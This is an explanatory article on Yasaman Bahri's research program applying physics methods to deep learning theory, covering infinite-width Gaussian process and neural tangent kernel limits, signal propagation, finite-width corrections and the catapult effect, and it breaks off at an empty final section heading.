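# Yasaman Bahri's research program: physics methods in the theory of deep learning

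## What is Yasaman Bahri trying to explain, and what does she expect physics to deliver?

Yasaman Bahri is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies how artificial neural networks learn and why they make good predictions on data they were not trained on. Her work is on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers and underlies today's language models and image recognition. She trained as a theoretical physicist and, mostly with collaborators, studies networks the way physicists study matter made of very many interacting parts. This means solving a simplified case exactly, working out corrections to it, and comparing the results with experiments on real networks.

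Neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) generalize, meaning that they do well on new data. AlexNet, which won an image recognition competition in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, and VGG, two years later, had more than 130 million. According to textbook statistics, such networks should overfit badly. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns in its data, while one with too many also learns chance features of its examples and then does badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* recounted in 2021 that for years nobody knew why neural networks generalize.

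The training procedure doesn't prevent networks from memorizing their data. Chiyuan Zhang of Google and colleagues tested this in 2017, Quanta Magazine reported, by training AlexNet and similar networks on manipulated data. The networks overfitted, but the same networks generalized well when trained by the same algorithm on unaltered data. An explanation of generalization therefore has to include the data as well as the network.

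The other half of the puzzle is that test loss (a measure of error on examples held back from training) often falls along a power law as engineers use more data or larger networks. With D training examples, the loss is roughly proportional to D^(−α), where α is a fixed positive number. If α were 1, doubling the data would halve the loss. If α were 0.1, halving the loss would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. Either way, a plot of loss against data on logarithmic axes is a straight line, which is strange for a system with millions of interacting parameters. Bahri set out to explain this pattern in *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, a talk to the American Physical Society in March 2023.

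### Networks, training and kernels

Each layer of a network holds a number of units called neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up together with a constant called a bias. A fixed nonlinear function φ then acts on the sum before it goes to the next layer. A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero. In the notation of Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, neuron i in layer l computes

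z_i^l = b_i^l + Σ_j W_ij^l φ(z_j^(l−1)).

The weights W and biases b are the parameters. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers.

Before training, the parameters are set to random values, called the initialization. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and each bias from one with variance σ_b². The weight variance is divided by n because a neuron adds up n terms, and without the division the typical size of the sum would grow without limit as the layer got wider.

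Training then changes the parameters to reduce the loss on the training examples. The basic algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the parameters a short way in that direction, θ → θ − η ∂(loss)/∂θ. The learning rate, η, sets the step size.

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine predicts the answer for a new input by combining the answers for its training examples, and the kernel determines how much each example counts. Researchers have used kernels in machine learning since the 1960s and understand them much better than neural networks, so they were excited to find limits in which a network becomes a kernel machine.

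### Three ideas borrowed from physics

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so physicists describe it with averages such as pressure and temperature instead of tracking each molecule. The fluctuations of an average over n independent parts shrink like 1/√n. They are about 10% for a hundred parts, 1% for ten thousand, and zero in the limit of infinitely many. The ideal gas law describes that limit, but it also works quite well for a real tank of gas.

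The obvious quantity to take to infinity in a network is its width. Wider networks tend to generalize as well as narrow ones or better, despite the complaint that networks already have too many parameters, so the limit is at least in the right direction. Bahri told Quanta Magazine that "statistical effects can become easier to deal with in those limits." She had in mind a 2017 result in which her group and another showed that an infinitely wide deep network, at initialization, is a Gaussian process, a type of random function for which one can calculate predictions with a formula.

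Researchers in that article already disagreed about how much this explains about practical networks. Mikhail Belkin, of the University of California, San Diego, compared a network to a Rube Goldberg machine, in which it is hard to tell which part matters, and hoped that the reduction to kernels would isolate that part. Zhang thought the connection was still incomplete. Practical networks have finite width, and their parameters can change a lot during training, whereas in the kernel limit each one barely changes. This is a serious objection, and Bahri concedes a good part of it in her lectures.

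In physics, a phase is a range of conditions under which a system shows one kind of behavior, with a sharp transition at the edge of that range. Water, for example, is solid below its freezing point and liquid above it. For a neural network, the learning rate or the variance of the weights can take the place of temperature. Knowing the phases is useful even when nobody can solve for the details, because it shows which settings will lead to similar behavior and where a small change will have a large effect.

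The third idea is universality. Close to certain transitions, materials with different chemistry obey power laws with the same exponents, because the microscopic details do not affect the exponents. An exponent for a neural network would be universal if it did not depend on the architecture or the dataset. In *Learning and prediction in artificial deep neural networks*, an undated seminar from her time at Google DeepMind, Bahri reported some regimes in which generalization scales universally and others in which the scaling comes from properties of the data and the architecture. A theorist can hope to calculate a universal exponent without knowing anything about the particular training data, such as photographs or English text.

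### From condensed matter to Google

Bahri earned her doctorate in physics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, under Ashvin Vishwanath. She worked on quantum condensed matter theory, the study of materials whose properties come from the collective behavior of many quantum particles. An older version of her website lists topological phases, many-body localization and non-Fermi liquids among her doctoral topics. She joined Google Brain, then a Google AI research group, as a resident in 2017, became a research scientist there in 2019, and stayed on when Brain became part of Google DeepMind.

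That is still her post, according to the current site, where Bahri describes two lines of research: the physics of learning and computation, and the use of machine learning to study materials. The second line is a separate subject. To the first belongs a 2020 review for physicists, *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, which she wrote with Jonathan Kadmon, Jeffrey Pennington, Sam Schoenholz, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Surya Ganguli. (Statistical mechanics is the part of physics that derives large-scale behavior, such as pressure, from the statistics of many small parts.)

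Ganguli, of Stanford, now directs the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, whose 17 principal researchers include Bahri. The Simons Foundation gives such collaborations up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. The foundation's announcement lists Bahri under the University of Maryland, presumably because the physics department there lists her as a visiting assistant professor. The collaboration's stated approach is to treat AI as a complex physical system, and Bahri describes her work in almost the same words.

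### The method, in her own account

Bahri describes her method most compactly in the abstract of *Scaling laws for deep neural networks* (2023), an invited talk at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. She named three "pillars": exactly solvable models, perturbation theory, and assumptions about natural data that have some experimental motivation.

A theorist can calculate the behavior of an exactly solvable model without approximation, as with the hydrogen atom in quantum mechanics. Bahri's solvable models of neural networks are mostly limits of large width. In *Deep neural networks beyond the limit of infinite width*, a talk at the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, Bahri (2020) named theoretical tractability and practical relevance as two things to look for in a limit. A limit can have one without the other, and most of the arguments about this research program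 are about how far this is true of the limits she studies.

Perturbation theory starts from the solved case and adds corrections in powers of something small. For a wide network the small quantity is 1/n, and a prediction f takes the form

f = f₀ + f₁/n + f₂/n² + …,

where f₀ is the answer at infinite width. At n = 1,000 the first correction is a matter of tenths of a percent, provided that the coefficients stay moderate. They need not. In the lectures by Bahri and colleagues the leading correction grows with depth divided by width, so a very deep network can be far from the solvable case even when 1/n is tiny. Some effects do not appear in such a series at all. Physicists call these non-perturbative, and Bahri's example is a sharp change in how networks learn once the learning rate passes a critical value.

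The third pillar is needed because nobody has an equation for natural images or language. A theorist can instead measure a property of real data and take it as an assumption. One such assumption is that images, which each consist of thousands of pixel values, lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. This pillar has the least theoretical support of the three, and any answer that depends on the data relies heavily on it.

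In the ICLR abstract, Bahri also described starting in a simple, controlled setting, testing the predictions against experiments, and then extrapolating to more realistic settings. At Perimeter, she reported "excellent agreement" between her solvable models of the learning-rate transition and practical networks. Such agreement is good evidence about the quantity compared but much weaker evidence about the rest of the solvable model, which could predict the transition correctly and still be wrong about what the network has learned.

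### What she has said is missing

Bahri has been fairly blunt about the gaps in deep learning theory, and the gap she stresses has changed over the years. In February 2020, she described the scientific understanding of deep learning as still in its early stages. Infinitely wide networks were an active research topic by then, and she had contributed several results, but she saw a gap between those results and a theory of finite-width networks.

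By the summer of 2022, when she lectured at the Les Houches school of physics in France, Bahri could teach two theoretical descriptions of the effects of finite width, so that gap had narrowed. She also made clear in those lectures that the limit she and her colleagues solve has no feature learning. Feature learning is change in a network's internal representations during training. Without it, the network relies throughout on the random features it had at initialization. Most researchers regard learning useful features as a large part of what deep networks are good at, so the theory's starting point omits something important.

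As of March 2023, Bahri wrote for the American Physical Society, the field lacked a full understanding of what governs scaling power laws and, "in particular, a prescriptive theoretical framework." Such a framework would presumably predict a power law's slope from facts about the data and the network, without first fitting a line through finished training runs. That winter, she also coordinated a program at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) with Cengiz Pehlevan and Haim Sompolinsky. According to KITP's *Deep Learning from the Perspective of Physics and Neuroscience*, deep learning had not brought a much deeper understanding of the sciences that use it, and a main reason was that nobody understood the principles of deep learning either.

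Bahri described her goal most broadly in the undated DeepMind seminar, where she called theories of representation learning and generalization "a grand challenge" and presented her work on scaling laws as one facet of it. That description of her best-known recent results is modest and probably right.

Bahri's expectations of physics are clearest in another undated abstract, *Emergent science at edge of physics and artificial intelligence*, written for a seminar at the SLAC laboratory in California. She wrote that the success of AI has far outpaced the understanding of its principles, but that researchers can understand it more deeply by treating it as a complex physical system. She wants to know how representations are best learned, shaped and controlled, partly because scientists in other fields now depend on them. She does not promise a complete theory in any of these abstracts or say when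 one might arrive.

Judging by her recent papers, she seems to think the next progress lies in studying representations and the structure of the data. As in her earlier work, she uses models simple enough to analyze. Two papers from 2025 and one from 2026 concern word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. The latest, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), traces the orderly geometry with which language models represent space, time and number to a symmetry in how often pairs of words occur together.

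### A larger claim by others

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues made a bolder forecast in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Bahri is not among its 14 authors, though she is one of 44 people they thank for feedback. One author, Jamie Simon, helped compile her Les Houches notes, and he and another, Dhruva Karkada, wrote one of the 2025 word-embedding papers with her.

Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a theory of deep learning, because training moves a network through the space of its parameters roughly as forces move a body through ordinary space, with gradients acting as the force fields. They see five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging: solvable settings, informative limits, simple empirical laws such as the power laws for loss, a growing understanding of settings such as the learning rate, and behavior that is universal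 across systems. They use "universal" more loosely than it is used above, to include different networks arriving at similar internal representations. They count the 2020 review by Bahri and her co-authors as part of a tradition, dating to the 1980s, of studying how typical networks behave rather than proving worst-case bounds, which are more common in classical learning theory.

They are optimistic partly because deep learning is fully observable. A researcher can record every weight and gradient and rerun the experiment, which is more than is possible in most sciences of complex systems. On this view, the obstacle is complexity.

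Simon and colleagues also set out seven standards for the theory. It should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down. Bahri's program does well on prediction and, judging by her abstracts, on humility. The "fundamental" standard is harder to meet, because they accept interim assumptions but want first principles to explain them eventually, and her third pillar relies on such assumptions about natural data. They list a theory of natural data among their ten open problems.

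Simon and colleagues differ from Bahri over where to start. They suggest that the kernel limit is the wrong infinite-width limit to study, because features stay frozen in it. They prefer one that shrinks the final layer's weights by 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the width. The network then has to move its other weights further to fit the data, so it learns features even at infinite width. Bahri's research page, *Foundations of Deep Learning*, calls infinite-width limits a backbone for later work, in which she includes other limits and the importance of parameterization (how weights scale with width). She may therefore agree with Simon and colleagues about what the theory should eventually cover. It is still open whether feature learning in real networks is a correction to the frozen limit or the main behavior of a different one.

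Any program that starts from infinite width also relies on the belief, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer's grid of points approximates a smooth flow of water. On this view, finite size saves money but typically makes performance worse. They admit that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can supply would refute it. Compared with the kernel limit, finite width does seem to have a benefit, because it restores feature learning. The hypothesis therefore looks plausible only for a well-chosen limit.

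Simon and colleagues answer the objection that people have tried for decades to build such a theory by saying that the systems worth explaining are recent and the field is much larger now, which is fair but proves little. They have a stronger answer to the objection that theorists understand only toy models compared with a large language model. They concede that the full job will take considerable time, but they point to partial theories that already help and that engineers can check, such as rules for tuning a small network and carrying the settings over to a big one. They also want a theory for the sake of safety, because it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. In her abstracts, Bahri instead argues from scientific understanding and the needs of other sciences.

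They expect a theory to settle their ten open problems within the next decade. One problem is to predict the exponents of scaling laws before training any models. As of April 2026, they judged that no framework could do this robustly across realistic settings. Three years earlier, Bahri had told the physicists that something close to this was lacking.

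## What can be calculated when a network is infinitely wide?

An untrained network computes a random function because its weights are random. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that this function is a Gaussian process if the network has one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) with infinitely many neurons. This means that the function's outputs for any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, so the mean for each input and the covariance for each pair of inputs describe it completely. Between 2017 and 2019 Bahri and others extended this result to deep networks and then to training.

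### The Gaussian process limit

The derivation in the lectures by Bahri and colleagues needs little more than the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal, whatever the distribution of each term. When two inputs, x and x′, are fed to the same random network, the sums in the first layer, before φ acts on them, are normal because the weights are normal. The covariance between a unit's sums for x and x′ is K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/n₀, where n₀ is the number of values in an input.

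A neuron in the next layer computes b_i + Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j⁰), a sum over n neurons. The terms are independent, and each has a variance proportional to 1/n, so the sum becomes normal as n goes to infinity. For the covariance, multiply the sum for x by the sum for x′ and take the average. Weights from different neurons are uncorrelated, so only the n terms in which the same neuron appears twice survive. Each contributes σ_w²/n times the same average, and the n cancels:

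K¹(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)].

Here E is the average over a pair of normal variables u and v with mean zero and the covariances that K⁰ assigns to x and x′. The neurons of this layer are also uncorrelated with one another and, being jointly normal, independent. The same argument therefore works for the layer after it, and in general

K^l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)], with the covariances of u and v taken from K^(l−1).

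The result at the last layer is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Averaging over the random weights reduces to one two-dimensional integral per layer.

Two groups derived the deep version in 2017. Jaehoon Lee, Bahri and four co-authors used induction from layer to layer, an argument Bahri later presented in a talk at KITP. The other group, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, proved convergence under broad conditions in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They also compared finite Bayesian networks with the corresponding Gaussian processes and found very close agreement in some cases. The argument is simplest if the layers become infinitely wide one after another, but widening them all together gives the same kernel.

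For ReLU, the φ that replaces negative numbers with zero, the integral has a closed form. Set σ_w² = 2 and σ_b = 0. The variance of each input then stays the same from layer to layer, and the correlation c between two inputs changes to

c′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π, where cos θ = c.

The deeper a random network is, the more alike it makes unrelated inputs look. Two orthogonal inputs start with correlation c = 0, which rises to 1/π (about 0.318) after one layer, 0.494 after two, and 0.605 after three.

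This matters for prediction. Given training inputs X with answers y, the Bayesian prediction for a new input x is an average over all random networks, weighted by how well each fits the training data. For a Gaussian process the average is a formula,

μ(x) = K(x, X) [K(X, X) + σ_ε² I]⁻¹ y,

where σ_ε² is the assumed noise in the answers and I is the identity matrix. A similar formula gives the uncertainty. Suppose there is one training example, without noise, whose answer is 1. For an orthogonal input of the same length, the network with one hidden layer predicts 0.318 and the one with three predicts 0.605. Nobody has to train anything, although the matrix K(X, X) is a practical burden. For 50,000 training examples it has 2.5 billion entries.

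Lee, Bahri and their co-authors computed such predictions for two standard sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They compared the results with those of fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the outputs of the whole previous layer, trained in the usual way. Wider networks came closer to the Gaussian process in accuracy, but the Gaussian process typically did better than any of them. Its predictions also tended to be more uncertain where the trained networks made mistakes. These results are striking for a model that learns no features, but engineers don't normally use fully connected networks for photographs.

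Convolutional networks pass the same small filter over every part of an image. Each layer has many filters, each producing a "channel," and the number of channels serves as the width. Novak, Xiao and colleagues, again including Bahri, extended the infinite-width limit to these networks in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018). The recursion also covers attention layers, which language models use, and residual networks, in which a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. In the recursion, the skip connection adds a multiple of K^(l−1) to K^l.

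*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) summarized how infinitely wide networks compared with finite ones. The infinite networks performed as well or better for many fully connected architectures, but worse for convolutional networks without pooling (a step that averages over neighboring positions). Nobody knew then which factors determine whether finite or infinite networks perform better.

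### How far a signal travels

In the ReLU example, more layers push every correlation toward 1. An infinitely deep network of this kind would predict the same answer for every input. Iterating the recursion therefore shows how deep a network can be before it can no longer distinguish between inputs.

Take a bounded φ such as tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The variance of each input quickly settles at a fixed value q*, and the correlation c between two inputs then carries the remaining information. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. Whether nearly identical inputs move together or apart depends on the slope, at c = 1, of the map from one layer's correlation to the next,

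χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* s)²],

where s is a standard normal variable. If χ₁ is below 1, small differences shrink. This is the ordered phase, in which the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate and a deep network gives nearly the same output for everything. If χ₁ is above 1, small differences grow. In this chaotic phase the random weights dominate, and the correlation settles at some lower value that is the same for every pair of different inputs. The output then no longer reflects which inputs were alike. The two phases meet along a critical line, χ₁ = 1, in the plane of σ_w² and σ_b².

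In either phase the correlation approaches its fixed point like e^(−l/ξ), where l counts layers and

1/ξ = −log(slope at the fixed point).

A slope of 0.9 gives a depth scale ξ of about 9.5 layers, and 0.99 gives about 99.5. At a slope of 1 the depth scale is infinite. (The lecture notes of Bahri and colleagues omit the inverse in their formula for correlations, which would make ξ zero at the critical line. Their formula for variances includes it, and their text implies it.) On the critical line information still fades, but much more slowly. The ReLU network above is on this line, because φ′ is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so χ₁ = 2 × ½ = 1. The gap between its correlation and 1 shrinks only as 1/l², and after 100 layers the correlation is about 0.996.

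The same number controls training, because the variance of the gradients changes by a factor of χ₁ at each layer as they travel backward through the network. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 shrinks the variance to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original value, while χ₁ = 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. Theorists therefore conjectured that a network is trainable only if signals can get all the way through it. Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and others worked this out for fully connected networks in 2016 and 2017.

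Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, tested the idea on a harder case, convolutional networks. They used neither skip connections nor batch normalization, which rescales the signals during training. Engineers could already train networks with hundreds of layers or more, but only by using such techniques, and it was unclear whether the techniques made the networks better or only made them trainable.

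They first derived the phase diagram for convolutional networks, which is the same as for fully connected ones. They then trained many networks on MNIST, with depths from 10 to 600 and σ_w² from 0 to 4. The networks that trained successfully lay in a region around the critical line, and the edge of that region closely followed the predicted depth scale, ξ. The curve they drew was 6ξ, so the theory explains the boundary's shape better than its exact position. Still, a calculation about random networks predicted which networks would learn, and this is one of the most direct successes of the research program.

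Being on the critical line keeps the average size of a gradient constant, but this was not enough for very deep networks because some directions in the signal can still grow while others shrink. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of every signal. A 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10,000 training steps, while one with ordinary Gaussian weights was still below 60% after 90,000.

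Very deep networks had a further problem on CIFAR-10. They fitted the training images perfectly, but their test accuracy fell with depth until it was barely better than that of fully connected networks. According to the theory, each convolution averages over neighboring positions, so after many layers only spatially uniform signals survive and the network loses the layout of the image. The group prevented this averaging at the start of training by putting all of a filter's initial weight at its center. With this "Delta-Orthogonal" initialization, they trained networks of 10,000 layers to 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and the number of passes through the data did not depend on depth.

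The theory of signal propagation had made it possible to train very deep networks, but the extra layers alone did not improve the predictions. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and test performance stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that skip connections and batch normalization probably do more than make training possible.

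### Why training becomes solvable

Training could easily have ruined this picture, because it changes the weights and makes them depend on one another. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, found that at infinite width it does not. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output for any input x changes:

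df_t(x)/dt = −η Σ_α Θ_t(x, x_α) [f_t(x_α) − y_α],

where α runs over the training examples and

Θ_t(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f_t(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂f_t(x′)/∂θ_μ),

with μ running over all the parameters. This Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The error on each training example pulls on the prediction for x, and the kernel sets how strongly.

The equation holds at any width, but it is not much use on its own. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the kernel is a sum over as many as trillions of parameters, depends on the random initialization and changes during training. At infinite width, the sum becomes an average that can be calculated with a recursion much like the one for K^l. This average doesn't depend on the particular random draw, and the kernel stays fixed during training.

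The kernel also stops changing. In the simplest case, a network with one hidden layer, the output can be written as a sum over n neurons multiplied by 1/√n, so that the size of the weights doesn't depend on n. The gradient for each weight then contains the same factor, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√n. The kernel barely changes because it is an average over neurons that barely change. The output can still change, because it adds up n changes of size 1/√n, each multiplied by another 1/√n, and n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. At infinite width, the network fits its data without any single neuron changing noticeably, which is also why it learns no features.

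With Θ constant, the equation is linear and has an exponential solution. On the training set,

f_t(X) − Y = e^(−ηΘt) [f₀(X) − Y].

The errors split into patterns, the eigenvectors of Θ, and each pattern shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue λ. A pattern whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to learn. If every eigenvalue is positive, all the errors go to zero, so gradient descent reaches a global minimum. This had been hard to prove because the loss of a deep network is a complicated function of its parameters. Simon Du, of the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that this proof was why learning theorists were so excited.

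The trained network's prediction for a new input x, averaged over initializations, is Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ Y, where Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the kernel matrix on the training set. This is the noiseless Bayesian formula with Θ in place of K. The two formulas generally give different predictions, but they agree if only the last layer is trained. In the earlier example, with one hidden layer, a single training answer of 1 and an orthogonal test input, the Bayesian prediction was 0.318. Gradient descent on all the weights gives half of that, 0.159. Lee and colleagues showed that the results of gradient descent do not, in general, match Bayesian inference in any probabilistic model.

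Lee and colleagues, who included Bahri, also worked out what the constant kernel means for the parameters. The network behaves as the linear model

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ_t − θ₀),

the first two terms of a Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀. It is linear in the parameters only, and can still be a very complicated function of x. They proved that the outputs of a network of width n stay within a distance of order 1/√n of this model throughout training, provided that the learning rate is below

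η_critical = 2/(λ_min + λ_max),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ. The reason for a limit of this kind is simple. One step of gradient descent multiplies each error pattern by 1 − ηλ, and if ηλ is greater than 2 the error grows instead of shrinking. In the linear model it would go on growing forever, whereas a real network may do something else.

### How well real networks follow the linear model

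The experiments of Lee and colleagues mostly agreed with the theory. They trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of the outputs followed the formulas throughout training. The Bayesian prediction differed noticeably. In another test, a five-layer network of width 2,048 learned to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images, and the linear model tracked even its individual weights well.

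These are very wide networks with very little data, which is where the approximation should work best. The group found that the error grew with the size of the dataset and fell with width. A more demanding test used a wide residual network with 1,024 channels and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The loss and accuracy curves of the network and its linear version matched closely. But the linear version used the finite network's own gradients, so the result was evidence for linear training, not for the infinite-width kernel. In the smaller tests, the finite network's own kernel also gave more accurate predictions than the infinite-width kernel. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the match could become much worse late in training.

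Lee and colleagues concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be operating in this regime, but added that some layers of modern networks might be far from it. That caveat has held up better than the conclusion. *Kernel Reboot* (2026), which is about networks that represent images and other signals, describes the infinite-width NTK's performance as quite poor compared with that of finite networks.

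The proofs also require impractically wide networks. For a two-layer network, the computer-checked theorem in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) requires between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ neurons on small examples. That width is enough to guarantee the result, but the approximation can hold at much smaller widths, as it did for Lee and colleagues with a few thousand neurons. The evidence for practical networks therefore comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

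### The dispute over kernels

By 2021 the question was whether the equivalence with kernel machines explained anything about the networks people use. Chiyuan Zhang doubted that it carried over to practical networks. He also told Quanta Magazine that he rather hoped kernels were not the answer, because it would be less interesting if the old theory were enough.

Mikhail Belkin replied that kernel methods may be old, but nobody fully understands them either. His group had found that kernel machines can also generalize well without explicit protection against overfitting, contrary to what traditional learning theory suggests. On this view, explaining kernels would be a large step toward explaining networks. This is a good argument for studying kernels, because the puzzle of generalization is not peculiar to deep learning. It does not resolve Zhang's doubt about practical networks, though, because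 kernels and networks could share this puzzle without being equivalent. Belkin himself spoke of complete equivalence as something still to be established, and Jacot claimed only that networks behave like kernel methods in some cases.

Researchers have since moved closer to Zhang's view of practical networks, though they still use the kernel results. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call the NTK framework "analytically elegant but conceptually limited," because a fixed kernel cannot describe how representations change. They still credit it with exact training dynamics and proofs of convergence, and note that researchers use the kernel to predict how trainable a network is and how fast it will learn. They say research has shifted since the 2020 review by Bahri and her co-authors, from random networks and fixed kernels to the dynamics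 of feature learning, but that there is still no quantitative theory of the crossover between the fixed-kernel and feature-learning regimes in networks of realistic width.

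## What happens when a network is finite and learns its own features?

In the infinite-width limit, a network's kernel is fixed and the network learns no features. Bahri began her third Les Houches lecture with this defect. The kernels of finite networks change, and she taught two accounts of how. The first adds a series of small corrections to the infinite-width solution. The second describes an abrupt change at large learning rates, which no such series can describe. Her papers from 2025 and 2026 study word embeddings, where one can calculate the features themselves.

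### Small corrections

The effect of finite width is easiest to see before training, in a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear function φ. At finite width, the neurons in a layer are not quite independent, because they all receive the same random signals from the previous layer. When those signals happen to be large in magnitude, every neuron's output tends to be large too.

Bahri and colleagues measure this with the average of z_i² z_j² for two different neurons, i and j. For independent neurons it would equal the product of the two separate averages. Each layer instead multiplies it by an extra factor of 1 + 2/n. The calculation runs over n² pairs of neurons in the layer below, and n of these pair a neuron with itself. Those count three times, because the fourth moment of a normal variable is three times its squared variance, and (n² − n + 3n)/n² = 1 + 2/n. After L layers the deviation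 from independence is

(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ 2L/n.

For 10 layers of width 1,000 this is 2%. For 1,000 layers of that width, the approximation gives 200% and the exact formula gives 637%, so the expansion is not much use at that depth. In the same lectures, Boris Hanin of Princeton University showed that the ratio L/n also determines how much one step of gradient descent changes the NTK.

Following the kernel through a whole training run is harder. Its rate of change depends on a new quantity, which contains second derivatives of the network, and the rate of change of that quantity depends on yet another. Let O₁ be the output f and O₂ the NTK, and define the rest by

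O_s = Σ_μ (∂O_(s−1)/∂θ_μ)(∂f/∂θ_μ).

For very small steps, with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time,

dO_s/dt = −Σ_α [f(x_α) − y_α] O_(s+1).

In general this chain of equations never ends. Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari, whose method Bahri taught, found that it can be cut off for wide networks, because O₃ and O₄ are of order 1/n while everything after them is of order 1/n² or smaller. O₄ therefore keeps its initial value to first order in 1/n. A theorist can then substitute the exponentially shrinking errors of the infinite-width solution into the equations and integrate three times to get O₃, then the change in the NTK, then the correction to the output.

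The resulting formula applies to almost any architecture and dataset, which is unusual for a result about feature learning. Late in training, the network again behaves like a kernel machine, but with a slightly different kernel. Bahri calls this "weak" feature learning because the change is small compared with the kernel.

A very small network shows how weak. Take one hidden layer, no φ, and a single training input, x = 1. The output is f = u·v/√n, where u and v are the lists of n weights in the two layers, and the NTK is just a number,

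λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n,

which is about 2 if the weights start with variance 1. When the network learns an answer y in very small steps, df/dt = −λ(f − y) and dλ/dt = −4f(f − y)/n, so λ² − 4f²/n stays constant. Suppose f starts at 0, the right answer is 1, and the width is 1,000. By the end of training λ has risen from 2 to 2.001.

### The catapult

All of this assumes a learning rate below 2/λ, the point beyond which training with a fixed kernel diverges. Engineers nevertheless train finite networks at higher rates than this. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained how with the same tiny network. Let the right answer be 0, so that the loss is f²/2. One step of gradient descent gives

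u′ = u − (ηf/√n) v and v′ = v − (ηf/√n) u.

Multiplying out u′·v′ and |u′|² + |v′|² gives two equations in f and λ alone:

f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

They are exact at any width. (The lecture notes have η² in place of the first η in the equation for λ′, which is a misprint.) Here is what they give for n = 100 and η = 1, starting from f = 1 and λ = 3:

| Step | Size of f | λ | Loss |
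|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 2.99 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.98 | 2.79 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 0.71 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1.37 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

At first the terms with 1/n hardly matter. The output roughly doubles at each step, as in the infinite-width theory, and λ barely changes. Once f is close to √n, which is 10 here, f²/n is no longer small and λ falls quickly. This brings ηλ below 2, so the error shrinks, and λ eventually settles near 0.18. Since λ measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, training has moved the network from a sharply curved region of the loss to a much flatter one. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

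The initial value λ₀ divides learning rates into three phases. In the "lazy" phase, below 2/λ₀, the kernel barely changes. In the catapult phase, between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, ηλ − 4 is negative, so every step lowers λ. The output cannot grow without bound, because that would make λ negative, and λ is a sum of squares. Above 4/λ₀, each step raises λ and training diverges.

In the catapult phase, the kernel changes by a large fraction however wide the network is, and Bahri calls this "strong" feature learning. For a network of width n, the change takes a number of steps proportional to log n, because f has to grow from about 1 to about √n. If f doubles at each step, a network of width one million needs only about 10 steps. The usual infinite-width theory doesn't capture this effect because it holds the number of steps fixed while n goes to infinity, so f never reaches √n.

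### How real networks compare

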